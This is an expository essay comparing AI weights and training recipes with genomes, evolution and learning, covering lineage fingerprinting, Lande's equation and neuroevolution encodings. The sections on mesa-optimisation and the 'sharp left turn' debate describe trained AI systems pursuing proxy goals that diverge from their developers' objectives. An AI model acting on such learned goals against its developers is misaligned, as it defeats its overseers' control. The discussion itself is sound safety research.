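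One participant in an online debate about evolution and machine learning compared the evolution of the genome, including the mostly hard-coded parts of the brain, to gradient descent on the weights, and learning within a lifetime to in-context learning. The participant called such analogies loose but not baseless, and had mostly used this one before developers began training chatbots on human feedback. In that kind of training, a second network scores the chatbot's answers. The participant compared this network to the more hard-wired parts of a brain, and the answering model to the parts that learn flexibly. Under that comparison, this stage of training would look more like learning within a lifetime, even to someone who thinks of pre-training as evolution.

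### The comparison with a newborn's DNA

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare weights with DNA in their 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes the comparison. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into its behaviour, and engineers know how to train a model but can't look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that modern chatbots are opaque, and that more sophisticated systems could be even harder to understand, predict and correct.

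In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the researchers who study the insides of networks "the biochemists of AI". They think these researchers are behind the real biochemists, even though AI researchers can read out every number in a network whenever they like, while no biologist can do the same for the atoms in a cell. The writer Robin Sloan (2025) independently made a similar comparison in *How the universe stores information*. Sloan recalls that mapping the human genome had less impact than people expected around 2000, because a gene may affect the shape of a nose only in the presence of several other genes and a particular protein. AI researchers also have a full readout, and it is also very confusing.

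The comparison illustrates the point about understanding well, but that point doesn't depend on weights being a genome. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, makes much the same point with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its builders adjust it until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They know the position of every cog but not which cogs make it turn around. Trott writes that, similarly, when a language model's weights are published, people know the weights and the exact arithmetic that turns an input into a prediction, but not how the weights produce the behaviour they observe.

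The comparison supports the book's conclusion less strongly when it comes to prediction, because people can often predict things they don't understand, provided that new cases resemble old ones. Parents who know nothing about DNA can predict that their newborn will probably walk, talk and look somewhat like them, because they have seen other children. Johannsen predicted the weight of beans without knowing what a gene was made of. Quanta Magazine reports that biologists now use AI models such as AlphaGenome to predict how differences in DNA affect an organism's traits, without first working out how the genes regulate one another. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about new cases that don't resemble old ones, such as a system far more capable than any that engineers have tested, where a record of past behaviour helps less.

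The book also uses a second image, in which engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. A passage quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* describes gradient descent as producing AIs "without any human needing to understand the cognitions that grow inside". In this image, the trained model is the plant. Trott compares the engineers to a gardener, who chooses the soil and the seeds but can't control how the plants grow. He lists the training data, starting weights, objective and architecture among the conditions that engineers set. The trained weights are therefore the result of development in the growing image, whereas in the DNA comparison they are what behaviour develops from. Either image can explain why engineers can build something they don't understand. But the two images put the genotype in different places, so the book doesn't really settle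 which part of an AI is the genome.

### A genome that works like a generative model

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), geneticist Kevin Mitchell and computer scientist Nick Cheney argue in the other direction, from machine learning to biology. They propose that the genome encodes a generative model, meaning a system that has extracted the general features of many examples and can produce new ones. They think this describes how a genome specifies an animal better than calling it a blueprint or a computer program does. No stretch of DNA matches a leg the way part of a blueprint matches part of a building, and DNA doesn't list steps in order as a program does.

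Their main comparison is with an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. If the network trains on pictures of horses, its first half, the encoder, squeezes each picture x into a short list of numbers z, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the list:

z = e(x), x̂ = d(z).

Training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Because z is too short to record every pixel, the network has to find features that horse pictures have in common. The numbers in z are called latent variables, and a single one usually doesn't correspond to anything as simple as the length of a leg. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a range for each latent variable, and the decoder works from a random draw within that range, so the horses it produces vary in their details.

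In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, the DNA sequence supplies the latent variables. Evolution is the encoder, compressing a lineage's history into the genome, and development is the decoder, expanding the genome into a new animal. Chance events during development correspond to the random draws.

Taken literally, this comparison counts against treating the trained weights as the genome. An autoencoder uses the same weights for every picture, so getting a different horse means changing z. In an AI system, then, z is closer to a context than to the weights, and the decoder's weights correspond to the cells that read the DNA.

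But Mitchell and Cheney also describe the genome as a network in its own right. Many genes produce proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down, and the DNA sequence affects how strongly each protein attaches. The genes are then the nodes of a network and these strengths are its weights. A simple version of such a network updates the activity x_i of each gene by

x_i ← s(Σ_j w_ij x_j),

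where w_ij is the influence of gene j on gene i, and s keeps activity between a minimum and a maximum. An artificial neuron uses the same kind of formula. Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* (2025), the university's announcement of the paper, accordingly describes evolution as an algorithm that constantly tweaks the weights in the genetic network.

This second description fits the comparison between weights and a genome well. A liver cell and a nerve cell have essentially the same DNA, but they receive different signals, and their gene networks settle into different patterns of activity. Similarly, two conversations can use the same weights and produce different activations, the temporary numbers that a neural network computes as it runs.

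Genomes and trained networks also seem to spread information in similar ways. Most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, most variants affect several traits, and a variant's effect may depend on which others are present. Breeders can still change one trait without disturbing the rest by selecting combinations of variants. Mitchell and Cheney compare this with networks that generate faces, in which a user can change a face's age or add glasses by moving z in a particular direction, while leaving other features alone.

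A decoder in machine learning exists before it receives z, whereas an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, and each time a cell changes type, it can read different parts of the DNA. Mitchell and Cheney also point out that engineers train each new machine-learning model from scratch, while an animal inherits a genome that evolution has already encoded. This is true of a model that starts from random weights, but a fine-tuned model does inherit an encoding, so the analogy fits it better on this point.

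Their paper is about animals and doesn't claim that a language model's weights are its genome, but it gives good reasons to think that weights and genomes store information in similar ways. Whether weights also play a genome's role in inheritance depends on what developers do with them, not on how they store information.

### What "LLM DNA" measures

Wu and colleagues, mostly at the National University of Singapore, use "DNA" differently, for a list of 128 numbers that summarises how a model behaves. They wanted a way to tell which models descend from which, including models whose weights are private.

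Their theory treats a language model as a function f that takes a text x and gives a score to every possible reply. The distance between two models is

d_H(f₁, f₂) = √( Σ_x μ(x) ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖² ),

where μ(x) is the probability of meeting the text x. Two models are close if they give similar scores on the texts that people are likely to use. A model's DNA is then any short vector τ that roughly preserves these distances, so that for every pair of models

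c₁ d_H(f₁, f₂) ≤ ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖ ≤ c₂ d_H(f₁, f₂),

with constants c₂ > c₁ > 0. Wu and colleagues prove that such vectors exist for any finite set of models. They rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result showing that multiplying long vectors by a suitable random matrix shortens them while nearly preserving the distances between them. The length they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

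Nobody can calculate d_H over all possible texts, so the researchers use a sample. They give each model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard test sets, and collect its replies. A separate network converts each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so "holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists. The researchers join the 600 lists end to end and multiply the result by a fixed random matrix to get the 128 numbers.

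Wu and colleagues prove that this DNA has a property they call inheritance. For any distance ε, there is a distance δ such that if f₂ derives from f₁ and d_H(f₁, f₂) < δ, their DNA vectors are less than ε apart. The proof simply sets δ = ε/c₂ and doesn't use the assumption that f₂ derives from f₁, so the theorem also holds for unrelated models that behave alike. A descendant that training has changed a lot may have very different DNA from its parent. A second theorem, which they call genetic determinism, states that models with similar DNA behave similarly, as expected of vectors defined to preserve distances in behaviour.

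The experiments are more informative than the theorems because they test whether behaviour preserves traces of descent. Wu and colleagues collected vectors for 305 models from 153 organisations. They took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated, trained a classifier on 80 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 92 to 93 percent of the time, depending on which network converted the replies into numbers. PhyloLM, an earlier method that applies a measure of genetic distance to models' output tokens, was right 74 percent of the time. Guessing that two models are related whenever they come from the same organisation was right 59 percent of the time, partly because about two thirds of the related pairs came from different organisations.

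These are good results, though each test used only about 33 pairs, and a random pair is probably much easier to tell apart than two separately trained models from the same laboratory. Traces of descent also appeared when the researchers replaced the test questions with strings of random words, such as "disdain chapel intention gymnast". Accuracy was 95 percent with the random words and 92 percent with the original questions, a difference well within the variation between runs.

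The method also suggested ancestors for models with incomplete records. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 had said they fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama, but not which ones. Vicuna's vector fell among the basic Llama models and Orca 2's among the versions trained for chat. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. Its vector moved 0.69 from the original after 10 problems and 0.80 after 10,000. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning changes local traits and leaves most inherited behaviour intact. Some of the first jump may be noise, however, because the models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of replies from an unchanged model would also differ.

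In biological terms, this "DNA" is part of the phenotype. Anyone can compute it by sending a model prompts and reading the replies, without seeing the weights. Developers don't copy the vector into a model's descendants, no process uses it to build a model, and editing its 128 numbers wouldn't change the model's behavior. It is more like a blood group, which courts used as evidence of paternity before DNA tests existed, although it isn't the material that a father passes on.

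The classifier identified some pairs of models as related that Hugging Face's records don't list as related, including models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. Wu and colleagues argue that such models probably are related and that the records are incomplete. But successive models from one company can share a recipe and much of their data without sharing any weights. The classifier also matched a Qwen model with Falcon, which another developer made. Similar behaviour might come from copied weights, a shared recipe, similar data, or training on another model's outputs, and the vector doesn't distinguish between them.

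The same problem affects the family tree that the researchers drew from the vectors. The tree broadly follows release dates and places Llama 3 after Llama 2, but the method they used, neighbour-joining, produces a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the items share ancestors. The experiments therefore support the weights mapping only indirectly, by showing that when developers do copy and fine-tune weights, enough of the parent model's behaviour usually survives to identify the parent.

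### Are the weights a body as well?

The main objection to treating the weights as the genome is that they produce the model's behaviour directly. DNA helps to build a brain, which then controls the animal's behaviour, but a language model has no such second stage. To produce each word, the computer multiplies numbers that represent the text by the weights, so the weights act like synapses. They also got their values from exposure to text, somewhat as synapses change with experience, whereas reading does not change a person's genes.

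Damage to a model's weights acts as both an injury and a mutation. If an injury destroys part of a horse's brain, the horse behaves differently, but its foals don't inherit the damage. If an engineer sets a million of a model's weights to zero, the model may behave differently at once, and anyone who fine-tunes the altered file will start with the same damage.

A defender of the weights mapping can reply that genomes do some computing too. Mitchell and Cheney cite the *lac* operon, a group of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. The cell reads these genes only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Sites on the DNA and the proteins that attach to them carry out this logic throughout the bacterium's life. Some RNA molecules in laboratory experiments go further and serve as both the inherited material and the body that selection acts on. Enzymes copy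 their sequence, and the same molecules fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions.

Something can therefore be a genotype and also function as a body. But this reply makes the weights resemble bacteria and RNA more than people. Someone who compares an AI's weights with a newborn's DNA usually has in mind the long, uncertain process between the genes and the adult's behaviour. A model with fixed weights has no comparably long process between its weights and its behaviour. Its context can greatly change what it does, but the network that processes the context is already complete.

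A comparison with von Neumann's automaton makes the same difficulty more precise. Its constructor builds a machine from a separate description, so there are two objects to compare. Loading a file of weights only copies the same numbers into memory. Only the activations and the output are new, so if the weights are the genotype, the phenotype has to be something the model does, because no separate body is built.

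### How the weights do on the four tests

The weights pass the copying test within a lineage of fine-tuned models, where each model starts from a copy of its parent's weights. They fail it when a company trains its next model from new random weights, because that model inherits the training recipe rather than the old weights. Qwen 3 might therefore be descended from Qwen 2.5 through its recipe but not through its weights.

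Trained weights also pass the test of whether later descendants inherit a change, although further training may weaken or overwrite it. They differ most from an animal's genes in that the inherited change came from training.

Whether the weights build the phenotype depends on what counts as the phenotype. If it is behaviour in context, they do, because the computer uses them to produce every part of that behaviour. If it is a finished, working network, the weights are already a large part of the phenotype, and the recipe and data built the network.

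The last test is whether the candidate stays the same while the phenotype varies. The weights pass this test in ordinary use but fail it completely during training. They would also fail in a system that kept adjusting them during use, because each conversation could change the weights that the next one started from.

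## Is training more like natural selection, development or learning?

If the weights are the genotype, every training step changes the genotype, so training must be a form of evolution. Many writers on AI risk use this comparison to forecast what training will produce. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, yet it produced humans, who use contraception. Training favours models that score well on an objective, so it may also produce a model that pursues other goals.

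### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early careful statement of this argument. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, whereas its designer was one, because they searched through possible designs. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces usually isn't one, but it could be, for instance if it predicted the results of several plans and chose the best. In that case they call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser.

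Gradient descent and the network it trains can have different objectives. Programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the network's, which is whatever goal gradient descent happened to find that scored well in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things get the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

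Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, it selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Plants follow rules of thumb that selection has tested, but people also make plans, and few people plan to make their genes more common. Someone can therefore competently decide to have no children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, but offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

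The argument relies on little of the analogy. A process must adjust a system according to how well it performs, and the system must end up pursuing goals. At least two different goals must lead to about the same performance in training, and the system must later meet conditions in which they lead to different actions. None of this requires genes, generations or a population, and the maze agent has none of them. Evolution adds a real case involving a very capable system. That case shows that a search process can have this result, but not how often gradient descent does. Using evolution to argue that the result is likely, not just possible, requires the two processes to be alike in more detail.

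People also use evolution to draw conclusions about how the search works and how fast AI abilities will grow. These conclusions depend on other features of evolution, so the analogy can hold for some conclusions but not others.

### How the search works

Biologists have an equation for how a population's traits respond to selection. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, places this equation, which the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s, at the core of the theory of how several traits evolve together:

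Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is the list of the population's average trait values, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation. The selection gradient β has one entry per trait, which measures how steeply relative fitness rises with that trait when the others stay the same. In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, the gradient is the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the average trait value. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries measure how much the heritable parts of two traits vary together.

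Suppose a population of birds has a heritable variance of 4 mm² in wing length and 9 g² in weight. The covariance is 3 mm·g, because birds with genes for longer wings also tend to be heavier. An extra millimetre of wing raises relative fitness by 5 percent, and an extra gram lowers it by 1 percent. After one generation,

change in wing length = 4 × 0.05 + 3 × (−0.01) = 0.17 mm

change in weight = 3 × 0.05 + 9 × (−0.01) = 0.06 g.

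The birds get heavier even though selection favours lighter ones. Selection on weight alone would have reduced the average weight by 0.09 grams, but selection for longer wings added 0.15 grams. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, calls these two effects the direct and indirect responses. In general, G deflects a population from the direction in which its mean fitness would rise fastest, as *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* explains for red deer.

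The gradient step from the first part of the report can be written in the same way:

Δθ = η∇(−L),

where ∇(−L) lists how quickly performance would improve as each of the weights θ increased. The step size η, a single number, takes the place of G. If the birds' two traits were weights and η were 4, the first would rise by 0.20 and the second would fall by 0.04, exactly in proportion to the gradient. Plain gradient descent therefore takes the steepest route, while a population can move only where it has heritable variation.

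Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, writes that Lande's equation "is literally gradient ascent", meaning gradient descent with the sign reversed so that it climbs. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both equations and many others into one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually a gradient, and the matrix M rescales it. M is a covariance matrix in natural selection and a constant in plain gradient descent. The bias b covers things like momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, and ξ is random noise. Adam, a popular training method, adjusts the step size separately for each weight and adds momentum. But Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so training's fit to it is only weak evidence that training resembles evolution in other ways.

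Grimmer's result is more specific. He considers a population that reproduces asexually, whose genotypes are lists of continuous numbers and whose offspring differ from their parents by random mutations of variance μ². He then follows one small group within it. If the group's average genotype in generation g is φ_g and its variance is σ_g², then

φ_{g+1} = φ_g + σ_g² ∇log F(φ_g) + ξ_g,

where F is fitness and ξ_g is noise. The group's variance acts as the step size, so a group without variation doesn't respond to selection at all. Mutation would make the group more and more varied, so Grimmer keeps it small by following a randomly chosen part of it, and this random choice shifts the average. The noise must therefore have variance μ² − (σ²_{g+1} − σ_g²). If the group's variance stays constant, for example, the noise has the same variance as the mutations. Many such lineages, weighted by their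 fitness, add up to the whole population.

With this noise, ordinary gradient descent simulates asexual evolution. Adam does too, but only after a change to its momentum. The proof assumes that variation within each group is small enough that log fitness is approximately quadratic across the group. An ordinary training run also has noise, but that noise comes from the random choice of text for each step and isn't tied to a mutation rate in this way.

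The mathematics can't show which mapping is right, because both a lineage and an individual can climb a slope step by step. In another paper, *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer uses the same equation but treats a training run as a lifetime. Evolution then takes place between runs, through changes to the starting weights and the learning rule.

The larger difference is in how each process finds the slope. Selection needs a varied population, whereas gradient descent calculates every change from a single set of weights. In pre-training, a passage of a thousand word fragments gives a thousand separate errors, one per fragment. A gazelle with fast legs, poor digestion and average hearing gives only one result, the number of offspring it leaves. Selection can distinguish the effects of legs and digestion only by acting on many gazelles with different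 combinations of these traits.

Grimmer describes a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues, who showed that randomly mutating a network's weights, and keeping or rejecting each mutation according to its effect, approximates gradient descent with noise. So on the weights mapping, it is reasonable to infer that training, like selection, will keep whatever improves the score, including shortcuts nobody intended, but not that it will be as slow or wasteful as selection. On the recipe mapping, developers take evolution's place and can reason about changes before trying them, so conclusions about blind search apply poorly.

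### Does reinforcement learning fit better?

In reinforcement learning, feedback can be nearly as sparse as it is in evolution. A model might write several pages of mathematics and get a single score for whether the final answer is right. In its simplest form, the average training step is

Δθ = η Cov(r, ∇log p_θ(a)),

where a is an attempt, r is its score, p_θ(a) is the probability that the model would make that attempt, and ∇log p_θ(a) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. Cov is the covariance. The Price equation, from which Frank derives his law, has a term of the same form, in which selection changes an average trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness.

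Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. Training makes the correct two more likely and the other six less likely. If one of the correct attempts contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. Similarly, a harmless gene variant can spread because it lies close to a useful one.

So the feedback in reinforcement learning is much more like selection than the feedback in pre-training. But the attempts aren't much like organisms, because the same weights produce all eight and no attempt has offspring. The training code also still calculates how each weight contributed to each word, which selection can't do. On the recipe mapping, the natural comparison is with an animal that tries things and repeats what brings a reward. The equation fits this comparison equally well, since the eight attempts can be eight things that one animal did.

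### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, draws a limited comparison between pre-training and evolution. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. The zebra hasn't learned this from rewards, and Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in animals is really the brain maturing. Engineers don't know how to run evolution, so they train a network to imitate text from the internet, which Karpathy says produces "ghosts" rather than animals. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to give a network a lot of built-in knowledge that methods such as reinforcement learning can then build on.

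Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that evolution "gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge" and doesn't really give us the knowledge itself. He pointed to the genomic bottleneck, which pre-training avoids by setting every weight directly. Karpathy agreed that the objection was fair. He said that during pre-training the network both picks up facts and develops general procedures, including those behind in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the procedures, because he suspects that models rely on their memory too much.

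Patel's objection seems right about facts. A model that knows the population of Lisbon got that from reading, as a person would, and no genome contains it. The comparison works better for procedures, because both a newborn's brain and a pre-trained model can learn things that nobody anticipated. Patel also calculated how much a model stores per word fragment during training and when it runs. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion fragments, which comes to about 0.07 bits of weights per fragment. When the model runs, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each fragment in its context, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not useful information, but they fit the idea of a slow process that produces a fast learner.

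In the same interview, however, Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. A person forms both kinds of memory within a single lifetime, so by this comparison pre-training is learning and the weights are a brain.

Pre-training is less like development, at least in the sense of a brain maturing. In ordinary surroundings, a zebra foal's genes largely determine how its legs and the circuits that control them grow. A new network has its full size and all its connections from the start, and its weights later take their content mostly from the data. If the recipe is the genotype, "learning" is therefore a better word than "development" for most of what happens in training.

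Commentators also disagree about whether reinforcement learning resembles human learning. Karpathy thinks people use it mainly for motor skills, such as throwing, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks people use it for intellectual tasks too, because assuming so helps him make better predictions of what they do.

### Can evolution make learning faster?

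If evolution mainly supplies a way to learn, then selection must be able to improve learning without passing on what any individual has learned. The idea that it can dates back to the 1890s, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, one of the people who proposed it. Animals that learn useful skills quickly are more likely to survive, so the heritable traits that helped them learn become more common, even though their offspring don't inherit the skills themselves.

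Grimmer models this with young birds that have to identify predators. Each mistake carries a small chance of death, ε, so a bird that makes k mistakes survives with probability

(1 − ε)^k.

If ε, the chance that a mistake is fatal, is 2 percent, a slow learner that makes 40 mistakes has about a 45 percent chance of surviving, and a fast learner that makes 10 has about an 82 percent chance. Both may end up equally good at spotting predators. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning, not just on the final skill.

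Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested the effect in small neural networks. They treated a network's starting weights as its genotype. In each generation, they trained every network briefly with gradient descent and scored it afterwards. To make the next generation, they added random noise to the best networks' starting weights. Nothing a network learned was passed to its offspring, so the Weismann barrier held, unlike in the genomic-bottleneck experiments of Shuvaev and colleagues.

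One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and selection alone both produced networks that kept the pole upright for all 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks lasted about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. Yet across 10,000 sampled situations, these networks responded much more like the successful networks than like untrained ones.

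The other task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. The networks' performance before training didn't improve over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez trained them fully, the evolved networks needed 148 passes through the data to reach a set level, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved. Ordinary networks learn to distinguish plants from animals before they learn to distinguish birds from fish, whereas the most evolved networks learned to distinguish all the categories at once.

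One reviewer doubted that selection was responsible and asked for a comparison in which a network trains a little, receives some noise and trains again, without selection. This reviewer also found it implausible that a genome would carry every weight, and thought evolution should prepare a network for many tasks, not one. The other reviewer wrote that the method largely rediscovered earlier work, beginning with Hinton and Nowlan in 1987, and that the results probably depended heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation. This second reviewer also suggested a simple explanation for the odd learning order. Evolution may have pushed the networks' internal representations of all the items apart, which would make any set of facts about them easier to learn.

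These are good objections, and without the missing comparison the tenfold speed-up is weak evidence about selection in particular. The experiment is still a useful example of a closer imitation of evolution. It also took a lot of computation. If every generation had 100 networks, as the first one did, and each network made 100 passes through the data, the whole process used about 40 million passes to save roughly 1,450. This is one reason developers rarely train large models this way.

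### How fast abilities grow

Quintin Pope objected to the evolutionary analogy in response to a forecast called the "sharp left turn". In this forecast, an AI's abilities suddenly become much broader, and the methods that had kept its goals in line with its developers' goals stop working. Supporters point to humans, who went from stone tools to computers in very little time by evolutionary standards.

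To explain the human case, Pope assumes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one step of evolution. Death wiped out nearly all of this learning until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes did. AI training already keeps what the model learns at each step, so Pope thinks an AI has no similar mass of lost learning that it could suddenly begin to keep.

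Pope argues that the same thing would happen in AI only if a developer created an inner learner, gave it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He mentions MAML, a method for training networks to learn quickly, which used only 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research, and AI models now do a growing share of that research. But he thinks forecasts of this should rest on evidence from AI rather than from evolution.

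Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's history. Animals already had many ways to pass on information besides genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit finds it odd that evolution didn't expand these for so long if passing on more would have been so useful. He suggests that the decisive change may instead have come when culture began to copy itself from brain to brain, which started a second evolutionary search. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits raises an ancestor's fitness by 50 percent. Ancestors could have been able to pass on such a string easily long before anyone discovered it by chance, and the change would then have been sudden. Since nobody knows which story is closer to the truth, Kulveit thinks Pope can't rule out something similar in AI.

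Pope answered that the older channels were already full. A full channel gives every generation the same head start, but abilities grow quickly only if each generation can pass on more than the last. This explains why teaching and imitation alone didn't lead to technology in other animals, but not what opened the channel in humans, which Kulveit says is unknown.

Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that the human case is evidence even if Pope is right about the details. He reasons that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and humans had consciously tried to spread their genes, most people would have found that reassuring about AI. Observing the opposite should therefore make them more worried.

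Pope replied in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sudden jumps. Seeing the human jump changes the odds on H as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(jump | H) / P(jump | not H).

Pope thinks the jump was almost certain with or without H, because of how evolution treats learning. The fraction is then about 1, and the odds of H don't change. If the jump instead had only a 50 percent chance without H, the fraction would be 2, and someone who gave H a 20 percent chance would raise it to 33 percent. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence for H unless Pope's explanation made the jump practically certain. Kulveit's doubts about the history are a good reason to think it didn't, but they don't show that the evidence is strong.

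The choice of mapping also matters here. On the weights mapping, lifetime learning corresponds to in-context learning, which a model normally loses. Kulveit's example was to explain something new to GPT-4, then open another chat and check whether the information carried over. The waste that Pope finds in evolution therefore also exists in AI, although a developer can reduce it by saving conversations and training on them. On the recipe mapping, lifetime learning corresponds to training, and a company throws away the result when it starts its next model from random weights. Pope accepts this, but points out that each leading model uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the old effort would add little. Neither mapping by itself supports a forecast of a sudden jump. Such a forecast would require an estimate of how much learning AI developers now discard and how much faster progress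 would be if they kept it.

### Whether learned goals match the objective

Pope also objects to using contraception as an example of a system that behaved well in training and then badly in use. Each person learns from birth, so growing up today is a new training run on new data, not the release of a system trained in the ancestral environment.

This is correct on the recipe mapping, where modern people show that the same recipe can produce different goals when the data change. A developer who retrains a model on different text should expect that too. However, the example is weak evidence about whether one finished model will pursue a different goal in a new situation. On the weights mapping, the genome is a finished set of weights and the modern world is a new context, so contraception is the kind of example the argument requires. But a person's goals form during years of learning, and a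 model with fixed weights has no such stage.

Mowshowitz doesn't find Pope's version reassuring, because if goals depend on the details of the data and training conditions, they may change each time developers train a more capable model in a new way. Pope replied that he couldn't see where else a system's goals would come from. Both points seem right. Developers have more influence over a model's goals than evolution had over ours, because they choose the data, but they have to use that influence well each time they train a model.

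The human example is also open to dispute. One participant in the debate argued that humans have done extremely well in evolutionary terms, since there are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Others answered that selection acts on genes, not species, and that birth rates in rich countries are now too low to keep the population steady. Kulveit considers evolution and brains a reasonable metaphor for a base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser, but notes that evolution kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except ours. However, humans are also the only animals that plan on such a large scale.

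On the recipe mapping, training is better compared to how a person's goals develop from rewards. Pope himself considers this comparison much more informative than the one with evolution. A child who enjoys sugar may come to want a particular cake, or to visit a grandmother who bakes, and may still want to visit her after losing the taste for sweet things. The reward shaped these goals but isn't what they aim at. Similarly, rewarding an agent for reaching doors could produce one that looks for red things. Developers can test for this directly by training an agent where two goals earn the same reward and then testing it where they don't. They don't need a theory of evolution to interpret the result.

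## What happens when a language model is made to reproduce under each mapping?

In neuroevolution, engineers who evolve neural networks have to decide which part is the genotype, because they must specify what the evolutionary program copies and what it changes. *Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026) lists what such a program requires: a genotype, a phenotype, ways of varying the genotype, and a way of scoring fitness. The engineers are free to choose the genotype, and their choice can affect the result even when the network and the task stay the same.

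### Listing the weights or generating them

The simplest choice is direct encoding, in which the genome is a list of the network's weights. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (2022) uses a function E to map a genotype x to a phenotype, and defines direct encoding as E(x) = x, which makes the genotype and phenotype identical. In indirect encoding, the genome is a rule or set of instructions that generates the network. For example, the g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues produced the weights of a much larger network.

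Suppose a network has two input neurons and two output neurons, with these weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 5 | 4 |

A direct genome lists the network's weights, for example (2, 1, 5, 4), so a mutation in one number changes one weight. An indirect genome could instead list a position for each neuron, with each weight equal to the output's position minus the input's. Inputs at 1 and 2 and outputs at 3 and 6 give the same four weights. If a mutation moves the second output from 6 to 6.5, both of its weights rise by 0.5. No mutation can change just one weight, and no set of positions can produce the weights (2, 1, 5, 3).

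The advantage of the indirect genome appears in larger networks. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them but only 200 positions. Kunze, Templier and Wilson (2024), in *Searching Search Spaces*, used a similar method with three coordinates per neuron. Their network to control a simulated cheetah needed 19,718 numbers under direct encoding and 1,102 under indirect encoding. They also evolved the rule that turns coordinates into weights. With the rule they chose as best, the cheetah's average score was 7,766, compared with 1,561 under direct encoding. Direct encoding did better on a simulated walker, scoring 2,694 against 1,944.

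If the phenotype is the finished network, an AI model is directly encoded under the weights mapping and indirectly encoded under the recipe mapping. *Indirect encodings*, a textbook chapter on neuroevolution, counts learning as indirect encoding because evolution supplies a starting point and a learning mechanism, and the full individual emerges from both. The genotype can also be a data set, as in *Behaviour Distillation* (2024), which evolves a small set of examples and trains a larger network on them.

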